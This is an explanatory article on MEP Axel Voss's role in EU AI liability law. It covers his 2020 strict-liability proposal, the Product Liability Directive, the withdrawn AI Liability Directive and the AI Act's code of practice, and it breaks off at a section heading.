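# Axel Voss on AI liability and the EU AI Act, from the 2020 liability report to the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

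## Who Axel Voss is, and how EU law assigns responsibility for harm

Axel Voss is a German lawyer and Christian Democrat who has sat in the European Parliament since 2009. Since 2020, much of his work has been on who should pay when an artificial intelligence system harms someone. He drafted the 2020 resolution in which Parliament asked for EU rules on this. He then led Parliament's work on the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. He also negotiated the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, for his political group.

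Before his election, Voss advised citizens at the Commission's office in Germany and then taught European affairs at a college in Koblenz for nine years, according to *Axel Voss*, a profile on the European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) website. In Parliament he belongs to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) group. Since 2017 he has coordinated the EPP members of the legal affairs committee (JURI), which handles civil liability.

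Most of a member's influence over a law comes from serving as rapporteur or shadow rapporteur. A rapporteur drafts a committee's text on a file and leads the work on it. A shadow rapporteur follows and negotiates the file for a political group that does not hold the rapporteurship. Voss was rapporteur for the copyright directive that Parliament approved in March 2019, whose most disputed article made online platforms legally responsible for copyrighted works that their users upload. He also negotiated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for the EPP, and was rapporteur of Parliament's special committee on AI from 2020 to 2022, the year it reported.

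Voss is not generally enthusiastic about digital regulation. After the GDPR passed, he complained that member states interpreted it inconsistently and that it lacked exemptions for small firms and clubs. He also rejected another proposal on the privacy of electronic communications. In early 2020 he published a digital manifesto and warned that Europe could become a digital colony of the United States or China. The way EU law treats harm partly explains why he nevertheless supported liability rules.

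### How an EU law comes about, and how a proposal can die

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, can each amend the proposal and must agree on the same text. A regulation applies directly throughout the EU. A directive sets out what national law must achieve, and each state has to write it into its own law by a deadline, which is called transposition.

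Parliament cannot start this process itself. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all its members can ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. The 2020 resolution was such a request, so its draft articles, though detailed, were not legally binding.

The Commission can also withdraw a proposal, as long as the Council has not acted on it. The Court of Justice set limits on this power in 2015, in *Council v Commission* (case C-409/13). The Commission had withdrawn a proposal on financial aid to countries outside the EU because Parliament and the Council were about to agree on a version it disliked. The Council sued and lost, but the judges held that the Commission must not use withdrawal as a veto over the legislature. It may withdraw a proposal when the planned amendments would defeat the proposal's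 purpose. It must give Parliament and the Council its reasons and, if either goes to court, support them with convincing evidence or arguments.

The Covington lawyer Louise Freeman explained in March 2025 that, in practice, the Commission notifies Parliament and the Council of its intention and consults them before formally withdrawing a proposal. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone expected the Court to uphold a withdrawal unless the Commission failed to justify it adequately. Parliament can ask for a law and amend one, but it has little means of stopping the Commission from withdrawing a proposal.

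### Fault, strict liability and product liability

Fault-based liability is the usual rule in European countries. The victim gets compensation only if the defendant acted wrongly and this caused the harm. For example, a shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor has to pay a customer who slips on it and is hurt. Under strict liability, a person has to pay for harm from a risk they control, even if they did nothing wrong. In Germany, the keeper of a car pays for injuries it causes on the road even if the driver made no mistake.

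Product liability is related to strict liability and applies to producers. The victim must show that the product was defective, but not that the producer was careless. heise's *Update for liability law* gives the example of an autonomous vehicle whose faulty software causes an accident. The manufacturer must compensate the victim, however carefully its programmers worked.

The choice between these rules decides who has to prove what. Under fault rules, a victim must normally prove the damage, a breach of a duty of care, and that the breach caused the damage. Suppose a clinic buys software that sorts scans by urgency. The software ranks one patient's scan last, and a doctor finds the tumour four months late.

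The patient can prove the harm, though perhaps not how much of it the delay caused. Proving fault is harder, because the patient has to identify something the developer or the clinic should have done differently, and the defendants hold the evidence (training data, test results, the settings the clinic chose). Even with all the documents, an expert may be unable to work out why the system ranked this scan so low, a problem lawyers call opacity.

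Autonomy also makes responsibility harder to assign. If the system went on learning after delivery, the developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and courts do not usually blame people for failing to prevent what they could not foresee. The number of suppliers adds to the difficulty. One company may have built the general model, a second adapted it with data from elsewhere, and the clinic configured it for its own use, so each can blame the others. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) raised this problem of the AI value chain with Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the Parliament, after incidents with AI agents had intensified the debate over who is responsible, including for harm during testing.

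National courts have not settled how much a victim may learn about how an automated system works. Frattone contrasts two rulings in a Verfassungsblog post. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected a company's credit-scoring formula as a trade secret. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the Dutch state's automated system for detecting possible welfare fraud violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The standard of proof and the meaning of fault also differ between countries, so a victim can receive compensation in one country but not in another for the same accident.

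### What the 2024 Product Liability Directive changed

The EU has had common rules on defective products since 1985, but lawyers long disputed whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, settles the dispute by defining software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, add that this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. They also class the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information, such as the content of an e-book, does not count as a product.

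A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account a product's ability to learn after its release, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This greatly weakens the argument that nobody could have foreseen it. The manufacturer also stays responsible for as long as it can supply updates. If its own software or a missing safety update caused the defect, it cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

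For the patient with the late diagnosis, the rules on evidence matter most. They work in steps:

- The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the software company to disclose relevant evidence, within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.
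- Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- If the patient has the documents but the matter is still too complex to prove, showing that a defect, or its causal role, is *likely* is enough, and the court presumes the rest.

All of these presumptions are rebuttable, so the company can still disprove them. For the last presumption, the European Parliament and Council stated in the recitals that a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works, or even why its workings make the proof difficult. This is a considerable concession to victims, but its practical effect will depend on what judges accept as "excessive difficulties" and as "likely", since the directive does not define either term.

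The patient can sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product, and each can owe the full sum. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU is liable too. A contract cannot exclude this liability.

### Whom the directive does not reach

The directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological damage; damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work; and the loss or corruption of private data. Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. So a job applicant whom a screening tool rejects because of her ethnic origin cannot claim under this directive, nor can someone whose savings an AI agent has invested badly. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the American bank JPMorgan,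 which leaves customers to bear the losses that an AI agent makes. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures people, but not if it only loses them money. Victims of these excluded harms keep any claims they have under other laws, such as those on data protection or equal treatment, subject to those laws' own rules on the burden of proof.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into cannot. Claims under it can be brought against those who make and supply products. The clinic in the example only uses the software, so a claim against it stays under national law unless the clinic has substantially modified the product. Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they work outside any commercial activity.

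Manufacturers also keep a defence that could matter a good deal for AI. They escape liability if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer might try this when a model fails in a way that no known test would have revealed. Knowledge is judged over the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so the defence should weaken as testing improves. States may depart from this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's draft omits it, while Germany, the Netherlands and several others keep it.

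### The deadline of 9 December 2026

Member states must have their national laws in place by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched that day under neither directive, and a correction in May 2026 closed the gap. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless an update or continued learning substantially modifies them. They then count as new products from that moment, which will matter for AI systems.

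Many states will be late in transposing the directive into national law. In the summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven at an early stage. It reported no known public progress in the remaining five, which included Spain and Portugal. Germany has since finished, bringing the total to at least four. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. It also reports that on 4 December, five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

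If a member state misses the deadline for putting a directive into national law, a person injured there cannot rely on the directive directly against a software company, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. The state's judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state.

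The laws will also differ where they exist, although the directive forbids states to be stricter or more lenient except where it allows them a choice. Reed Smith noted that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, and doubted whether the directive permits this.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, sets requirements that apply before harm occurs. It sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject to transparency rules, but most face hardly any requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which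 other companies build into their products. Their providers must document them and publish a summary of the training content, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can comply. The code also covers responsibility within a provider's organisation, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a provider should divide the oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risks among its own people. Authorities can fine companies that break the Act. Injured people can complain to an authority and in some cases demand an explanation, but the Act gives them no right to compensation.

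The AI Act can still help victims in court. If an AI product breaks one of the Act's mandatory safety requirements, and that requirement exists to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, the court must presume under the new product liability rules that the product is defective. The Act helps less in a fault-based claim. Frattone points out in her Verfassungsblog post that judges can use the Act's duties as a benchmark for what a careful developer or user would have done. But the claimant still has to prove the breach and, under the ordinary rules of most countries, that it caused the harm.

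## The 2020 liability report and the Commission's weaker proposal of 2022

Voss (2020) argued in his draft report of 4 May, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, that European liability law mostly worked. Victims could keep suing producers under the Product Liability Directive, and ordinary fault rules usually let them sue a hacker who had interfered with a system. He saw one gap, in claims against the person who decides to use an AI system, controls the risk and benefits from it. Voss called this person the "deployer", which Parliament later changed to "operator".

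Suppose a delivery robot knocks someone down on the pavement. The injured person has no contract with the delivery company and may not have known the robot was there. If they sue for fault, the company can answer that the robot acted by itself. Voss compared the operator to the owner of a car or a pet. A dog owner cannot foresee everything the dog will do, but chose to keep it and has some control over it. Many national laws hold the owner strictly liable for that reason.

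To close the gap, Voss attached to his 2020 report a complete draft regulation of fifteen articles for the Commission to propose. The draft had one set of rules for a short list of dangerous AI systems and another for all other AI systems.

### Strict liability for five kinds of system

Strict liability would apply to systems whose autonomous operation could cause significant harm in a way that is "random and impossible to predict in advance". By random, Voss mainly meant that nobody can know beforehand who will be hurt. His examples were people on a public square or in a neighbouring house. He contrasted them with a patient in surgery or a customer at a sales demonstration, who are known in advance and have usually agreed to the use of the system. The list had five entries:

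- unmanned aircraft, which include delivery drones
- vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, which can drive without a human ready to take over
- autonomous traffic management systems
- autonomous robots
- autonomous machines that clean public places

The list was closed, so a court could not add to it. The Commission would review it every six months with a committee of national experts and interested groups, and could change it unless Parliament or the Council objected. The entry "autonomous robots" was very broad for a closed list, and Voss noted that the list should become about as detailed as the EU's annex on vehicle types.

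The operator of a listed system could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. It was exempt only if the harm resulted from force majeure, an outside event beyond anyone's control, or if the victim was mainly to blame. It also had to hold liability insurance, as car owners do. Compensation covered medical costs and lost earnings and, after a death, the funeral and support for dependants, but not pain and suffering. Voss capped compensation at EUR 10 million for all deaths and injuries caused by a single operation of the system, and at EUR 2 million for property. Once the operator had paid the victims in full, it could try to recover the money from the producer if the system was defective.

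### Presumed fault for all other systems

Operators of all other AI systems would be liable only for fault, which the court would presume unless the operator disproved it. Voss allowed two defences. The operator could show that the system had been switched on without its knowledge even though it had taken all reasonable measures to prevent this, or that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and regularly installed all updates. If a hacker caused the harm and could not be found or could not pay, the operator would have to pay instead.

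This would have helped the patient whose scan the clinic's software ranked last, because the clinic would have had to justify its conduct. But the recitals also made the second defence fairly easy. A clinic that bought certified software would be presumed to have chosen it carefully. If it proved that it had monitored the software regularly and reported irregularities, it would also be presumed to have operated it carefully. Installing every available update would create a similar presumption for maintenance. A well-run clinic would therefore probably win, and the patient would get no compensation from it. The rule would have helped mainly against operators that were careless or kept poor records.

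Voss excluded discrimination, breaches of privacy and other harm to personal rights from both tracks. He argued that specific laws, such as those on equal treatment and data protection, dealt with them better.

### Voss's reasons

When he presented the draft on 12 May 2020, Voss said that self-driving cars and parcel drones endangered an unpredictable number of innocent people, according to the EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020). He also warned against applying the stricter rule to anything less dangerous, because overregulation could hold back a useful technology.

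Voss argued on economic grounds that companies could raise money and buy insurance more easily if they knew what they might have to pay, and that people would accept the technology more readily if they were sure of compensation. This is also why he wanted a regulation, with the same rules in every member state, and a five-year transition period for industry. "Our economic survival is at stake", he said before the October vote, as reported in Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*.

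He made his best argument, a narrower one, on the day of the plenary debate, when he told the EPP Group that the aim was to cover harm from high-risk systems "when there is neither a defect nor a fault". A company might fly a drone according to the rules, and the manufacturer might have built it as safely as anyone could expect, but the drone could still respond wrongly to a gust of wind and come down on a crowd. The victims would then get nothing under either product liability or fault liability. Voss thought the company that earns money from the flight should bear the loss.

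### What Parliament changed

Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution kept Voss's two tracks and most of his articles. It also kept his comparison to a car but dropped the one to a pet.

Parliament's largest change was to include backend operators, unless the Product Liability Directive already covered them. A backend operator continuously defines how the technology works and supplies data and essential support, for example a software company that runs the navigation for other companies' drones. Voss had left these firms out and wanted them to fall under the same rules as producers. Parliament reasoned that they may control the risk more than the company that sends the drone out. A victim could claim the whole sum from either operator, and the two would then divide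 it according to how much control each had.

Parliament also added "significant immaterial harm" that led to a verifiable economic loss. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool might then have had a claim if she could show how much income she had lost, though Parliament left the minimum amount open. Producers would have to give information to victims, whereas Voss had required them to help only operators.

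The list of high-risk systems in the adopted text is blank. Parliament asked for an exhaustive list but removed Voss's five entries, so the Commission would have had to decide from the start which systems belonged on it. As a safeguard, Parliament also asked for strict liability for an unlisted system that has repeatedly caused serious harm, but none of the articles it attached to the resolution provides for this.

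Parliament cut the caps to EUR 2 million for death and injury and EUR 1 million for property damage and immaterial harm. Voss had set a "maximum total amount" for one or several persons, but the adopted Article 5(1) sets a maximum amount for harm to "an affected person".

### Six people and one drone

Suppose a delivery drone falls on a square and injures six people, each of whom has EUR 500,000 in medical costs and lost earnings. Under Voss's draft, the drone is on the list and the EUR 3 million total is well below the EUR 10 million limit, so the operator or its insurer pays all of it.

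Suppose the Commission had also put drones on Parliament's list. If the cap of EUR 2 million applies to each person, all six again receive EUR 500,000. But under Article 5(2), if the combined compensation for several people injured in one accident exceeds the "maximum total amounts" in the article's first paragraph, the court must reduce every payment in proportion until the total is within the limit. If EUR 2 million is such a total, each victim receives two thirds of the loss, about EUR 333,000, and bears the remaining EUR 167,000 or so.

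The text supports both readings. One recital explains that the ceiling is low because it refers to the harm of "a single person", which favours a cap per person. Another encourages member states to set up special funds for events with collective damage far above the maximum amounts, which makes more sense if the maximum is a total. The inconsistency is most likely an editing mistake. Article 5(2) keeps the wording of Voss's draft, where it fitted a total cap, and Parliament seems to have rewritten the first paragraph without adjusting the second.

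The difference matters for large accidents. Twenty people with losses of EUR 2 million each could claim EUR 40 million under a cap per person, four times Voss's limit, but would share EUR 2 million under a total cap. An insurer could not have priced the compulsory cover without knowing which cap applied. The Commission did not have to settle this in its own proposal, because it proposed no strict liability and so no caps.

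### Objections to making the operator pay

Some scholars doubted that Voss and Parliament had chosen the right person to hold liable. In her Verfassungsblog post, Frattone wrote that strict liability for everyone who uses a high-risk system might be disproportionate, because it would also reach people with no expertise. Insurance and a cap reduce this problem, and most car owners also lack technical expertise. But a driver can brake, while the owner of an autonomous machine may be able to do little more than switch it off. The comparison with a pet, which Parliament deleted, was therefore arguably better than the comparison with a car.

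Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, described autonomous systems as making decisions that their software does not fully determine, which challenges liability law in general. The manufacturer usually has far more influence than others over how such a system behaves. Zech (2022), in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, found that Parliament had not conclusively settled manufacturers' responsibility.

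The adopted articles support Zech's point. The Product Liability Directive applies to a backend operator that is also a producer, but the new regulation would take precedence if a frontend operator, the one that puts the system to use, is also the producer. A company that builds its own drones, flies them and runs their software fits both descriptions. Parliament added that the regulation prevails if there is only one operator. That rule covers this company but not a group that has split the work between two subsidiaries.

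Voss could reply that he had always meant the two laws to work together, and that the victim needs one obvious person to sue. The operator is usually easier to find than the programmer. This argument is convincing for the drone over the square, but less so when a small firm rents an AI system from a large one, because the small firm would have to pay first and then sue its supplier.

Voss's closed list of high-risk systems covered only transport and machines that move about among strangers. By his criteria, medical software could hardly have been added later, since a clinic knows its patients. The AI Act applies the term "high-risk" to a much wider group of systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study that Parliament published in July 2025, called for strict liability for high-risk systems as the Act defines them, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study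 recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. That goes well beyond Voss's 2020 proposal.

### Whether insurers would develop the cover

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers offer it. Voss admitted that they lacked data on past claims involving AI, but he was confident that they would adapt existing policies or create new ones. He therefore rejected a taxpayer-funded compensation fund, except as a temporary measure by member states after a disaster.

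Parliament was less sure. It agreed that there should be no permanent EU fund, but expected that an insurance market left to itself would probably produce uniform policies at excessive premiums, and that operators would buy the cheapest. It asked the Commission to work with insurers on better products and to look into insuring the product instead of the person responsible for it.

Events have supported both views. In April 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began to sell the kind of new product Voss expected, a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than it should. But other insurers moved to keep AI out of their ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that remove harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A business whose insurer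 adopts such a clause has to buy separate cover or carry the risk itself.

Voss's forecast is more convincing for the machines on his own list. Insurers have covered vehicles and aircraft for decades, and they know what a broken leg costs, whether a person or a machine was steering. German law already requires liability insurance for drones. Insurers have much less experience with software that gives wrong advice to thousands of customers at once. Voss was also predicting how insurers would respond to a legal duty with fixed maximum sums, which the EU never created.

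### What the Commission proposed in 2022

The Commission answered Parliament's request on 28 September 2022, the same day it proposed the new Product Liability Directive. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have made it easier for victims to prove claims they could already bring under national fault rules, but it contained no strict liability, no compulsory insurance and no general presumption that the operator was at fault.

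Under Article 3, a person who suspected that a high-risk system, as defined in the AI Act, had harmed them could ask its provider or user for the relevant records. If the provider or user refused, a court could order disclosure, even before the person sued, provided that the claim was plausible. The order was subject to the same limits as under the new Product Liability Directive. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

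Under Article 4, the court would presume a causal link between a company's fault and what the AI system did if three conditions were met. The victim had to prove the fault, meaning the breach of a duty directly intended to prevent this kind of damage, unless the court already presumed it under Article 3. It had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output. The victim also had to prove that the output had caused the damage. The company could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its fault could not have had this effect.

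The presumption had further limits. Against the provider of a high-risk system, only breaches of certain AI Act requirements could trigger it, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. It did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other systems, it applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

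The Commission's 2022 proposal was much weaker than Voss's second track, which would have made the operator of an ordinary AI system prove that it was not at fault. The Commission left the victim to prove fault and offered help with proving causation. It said it did not want to reverse the burden of proof, because this might expose companies to higher risks and slow the use of AI.

In other respects the proposal was broader than the 2020 texts. It covered claims against providers as well as users, for any damage that national law compensates, including discrimination. It set no caps on compensation and let member states keep rules that were better for victims.

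The European Commission said it left out strict liability mainly because national legal traditions differed and products that could endanger the public at large were not yet widely available. The 233 responses to its consultation were also split. Citizens, consumer groups and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses found strict liability disproportionate. The Commission promised to review both strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after the deadline for national laws. States would have had two years to pass those laws, so the review could have come as late as seven years after the directive entered into force.

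### The drone case under the Commission's proposal

The six people on the square would now have to sue the delivery company for fault. They would have to establish the following:

1. The company broke a duty meant to prevent such injuries, for example by sending the drone outside the area in which it was allowed to fly.
2. It is reasonably likely that this breach influenced what the drone's AI system did. The Commission itself gave the example of damage outside a system's permitted area of operation.
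3. The AI system's output caused the crash, and not, say, a broken rotor.
4. They suffered the injuries and losses they claim.

The court would then presume that the breach had led to the AI system's behaviour. If the drone counted as high-risk under the AI Act, the victims could also seek a court order for its records. If they won, each could recover the full EUR 500,000, as far as national law allowed.

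If the company had followed every rule, the presumption would not apply and the victims would lose their claim against it. Voss had wanted strict liability for exactly this case. The victims might still succeed against the manufacturer if the drone was defective. They might also succeed under national law, depending on the country where the drone came down. Germany, for example, already makes the keeper of a drone strictly liable, and the proposal would have left that rule in place.

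Mindy Duffourc, a private law scholar, made a similar criticism in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. She argued that the proposal left the meaning of fault to national law, although the basic difficulty with AI is often finding anyone who was at fault. Her example was medical AI whose reasoning nobody can follow. She thought national courts might do better by gradually adapting their own rules, and did not conclude that the EU should impose strict liability.

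The patient with the late diagnosis might not have benefited at all. According to a recital, the directive did not cover damage that followed from a human decision if the AI system had only provided information or advice. The clinic could argue that its software only suggested an order and that the staff decided which scan to read first. Frattone objected in her Verfassungsblog post that people often follow such suggestions without checking them properly. She thought judges could have avoided this result by drawing on the Court of Justice's *Schufa* ruling on credit scores and attributing the harm to the system where its advice had largely shaped the human decision.

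## Voss on the AI Act and general-purpose models, 2022 to 2026

Parliament began work on the AI Act before the Commission had proposed anything on liability, and Voss thought this was the wrong order. "We have requirements on AI and only then should we talk about liability?" he asked the legal affairs committee on 28 March 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Axel Voss expects intense discussions in European Parliament*. He added that the Commission's liability proposal would come too late.

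Voss was drafting the legal affairs committee's opinion on the Act. The internal market committee (IMCO) and the civil liberties committee were in charge of Parliament's text, but the legal affairs committee had exclusive powers over some parts of it.

### The 2022 opinion

Voss wanted the Act to treat few systems as high-risk. In *AI Act’, Axel Voss fears impact of GDPR*, a 2022 interview with Mangin, he suggested that a system should count as high-risk only if it is intended for a critical use in a critical area. This would exclude a car's navigation system and some systems in a power grid. The final Act similarly exempts a system in one of the listed areas from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

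He also worried about training data. The GDPR bars companies from processing personal data without a legal basis, but Voss argued that developers need a lot of good data, not least to avoid discrimination. He suggested a "surgical" review of the GDPR, artificially generated data, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. In the March debate, Pascal Durand, a French liberal speaking for a Danish colleague, objected that opening up citizens' data without their consent was hardly trustworthy.

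The committee adopted the opinion on 5 September 2022 by 17 votes to 1, with only Cornelia Ernst of the Left group against. The text, the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), contained three exemptions:

- The Act would not affect research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, as long as the work respects fundamental rights and EU law.
- The high-risk requirements would not apply to systems used strictly between businesses, provided they pose no risk to health, safety, the environment or fundamental rights.
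- Open-source systems would be exempt until someone puts them into service or charges for them.

The Act classes systems as high-risk because they may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, so few high-risk systems could have met the condition for the business exemption.

The opinion also reduced duplication. A company that already had to run a risk management system under another EU law could meet the AI Act's requirements within that system, and would not have to report the same serious incident twice. But some amendments were stricter than the Commission's proposal. Providers would have had 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days, and people harmed by an AI decision could have demanded an explanation. The opinion did not amend the list of high-risk uses or the article on training data, which were two of Voss's main concerns.

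The most interesting part for liability is the article on general-purpose systems. Under it, a company that bought a general image recognition system and adapted it to sort hospital scans by urgency would have become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original developer would still have had to meet most of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data quality and accuracy, if its system could be used in this way. It would also have had to guard against foreseeable misuse and give the second company the information it needed to comply.

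These were substantial duties, and the committee voted for them almost three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They would have made it harder for the companies in a supply chain to blame one another. But under the same article, suppliers of "general purpose application programming interfaces" were not providers. Developers often sell access to their models through such interfaces, so some might have claimed to be exempt.

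### Foundation models and the vote on the Act

In 2023 Voss negotiated the Act for the EPP in the civil liberties committee, while his Irish colleague Deirdre Clune did so in the internal market committee. By then members were adding duties for foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. When the two committees voted on 11 May, Clune said the EPP had wanted such rules from the start, as well as a framework for sharing information along the value chain, according to the EPP Group's *Don't fear AI, but regulate risks* (2023). The group has an interest in claiming credit, but Voss's 2022 opinion supports her on information sharing.

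Voss welcomed the Act on the same occasion and complained that some people had a "fear-driven approach" to AI. He wanted less paperwork for small firms and start-ups, and he wanted police to be able to use biometric recognition to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks and investigate crimes.

The final compromise left many EPP members dissatisfied. A week before Parliament's vote, Voss drew up ten tasks for the Commission to make it a little easier for them to approve the Act, according to Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024). The Act, Voss (2024), in *Ten steps to make the AI Act an EU success story*, wrote, was "complex and rather complicated" and could widen Europe's gap with other regions. He asked the Commission to:

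1. speed up work on technical standards, including those for general-purpose models, and make them the main way for small firms to comply
2. publish guidelines, model contracts and templates at least six months before the duties they explain take effect
3. look for overlaps and contradictions between the Act and other EU laws, and clarify how the laws relate
4. do the same for the supervisory authorities, and say which one leads
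5. set common principles for sandboxes, and organise them by industry instead of having many similar national ones
6. build a tool with which small firms can check their own compliance, and presume that those which pass it comply
7. explain how developers can get good training data without violating data protection, copyright or personality rights
8. present an AI roadmap with concrete investment sums
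9. pay enough to attract real experts to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models
10. suspend fines, and encourage member states to do so, until the other nine steps are complete and companies know clearly enough what the Act requires

The tenth point is the most radical. Parliament was about to approve a law with heavy fines, and Voss was asking the Commission to postpone them for an indefinite period. Some of his conditions were outside the Commission's control, since it does not write the technical standards. But he was right to worry about the standards, which were not ready in time. This became a main reason for delaying parts of the Act in 2026. None of the ten points concerned compensation for victims, although the AI Liability Directive was still before Parliament.

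Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. That summer Voss told Kroet and Armangau, in *'Avoid repeating GDPR mistakes with AI,' Axel Voss warns EU*, that the EU should not let each member state interpret the new law on its own, as it had with the GDPR. Under the GDPR, he said, common interpretations emerged only in cross-border cases and took years. He wanted a strong AI Office to lead on interpretation and on overlaps between laws. He also thought the Act had gaps on generative AI, copyright and the enforcement of individual rights, and hoped for a supplementary law.

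Voss's call for a strong AI Office is compatible with his request to suspend fines, because in both cases he wanted one authority to settle what the rules meant before companies were fined for breaking them. Suspending fines would have left people less protected in the meantime, since the threat of a fine is one reason companies take precautions.

### The dispute over the code of practice

The AI Act describes the duties of general-purpose model providers only in broad terms. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The Commission asked 13 independent experts to write the details into the voluntary code of practice, and it promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Most large providers therefore had good reason to follow the code, whatever it contained.

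The experts' first draft treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, Fortune reported in March 2025. In the second draft, they replaced this with large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values. Both drafts also covered large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, from March 2025, the experts moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights to a list that providers could choose to consider.

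On 25 March Voss and seven other negotiators of the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, that an optional assessment "was never the intention" of the agreement between Parliament and the Council. The other signatories included Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council. The rest were Social Democrats, liberals, Greens and Voss's EPP colleague Clune. Two weeks later Voss and Benifei also defended the liability directive together.

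Their legal argument went as follows:

1. The purpose of the Act, set out in its first article, is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law.
2. Article 51 decides *which models* fall under the stricter rules. The Act presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model because of its capabilities, its size or its reach.
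3. *Which risks* the provider must then assess is a separate question. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
4. The drafters had mixed up the two questions. They used criteria about a model's capabilities, which belong to step 2, to decide which risks a provider had to examine in step 3.
5. Once a model has been designated, its risks are already significant because of its power or reach. The drafters should not narrow them further by asking how severe each one is. The signatories compared this to the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms.
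6. The Court of Justice has held that only the legislature may adopt the essential rules on a subject. The drafters of a code therefore cannot make optional what Parliament and the Council made compulsory.

For example, a chatbot with millions of users might distort an election by steering them towards one party. On the signatories' reading, the provider of a designated model must look for this risk, whereas the third draft would have let the provider decide not to.

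The argument is strong on the main point because the definition names fundamental rights, so a provider cannot treat them as optional. Step 5 is weaker because the definition limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, words that the letter does not quote. A simple screening program can also discriminate against job applicants, so a provider could argue that discrimination is not specific to very capable models. The Act therefore connects the two questions to some extent, and the drafters had some basis for considering capabilities when they selected risks.

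At first, a Commission spokesperson told Fortune only that the Commission would answer in due course and would not take a position before the final draft. Marietje Schaake, a former member of Parliament and one of the drafters, acknowledged the signatories' suggestions and said that the experts looked forward to discussing the final version with everyone involved. Benifei had met the AI Office's staff on the day of the letter and thought there was "space for improvement". He suspected that pressure from the United States had contributed to the changes.

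### The final code and the complaint about late changes

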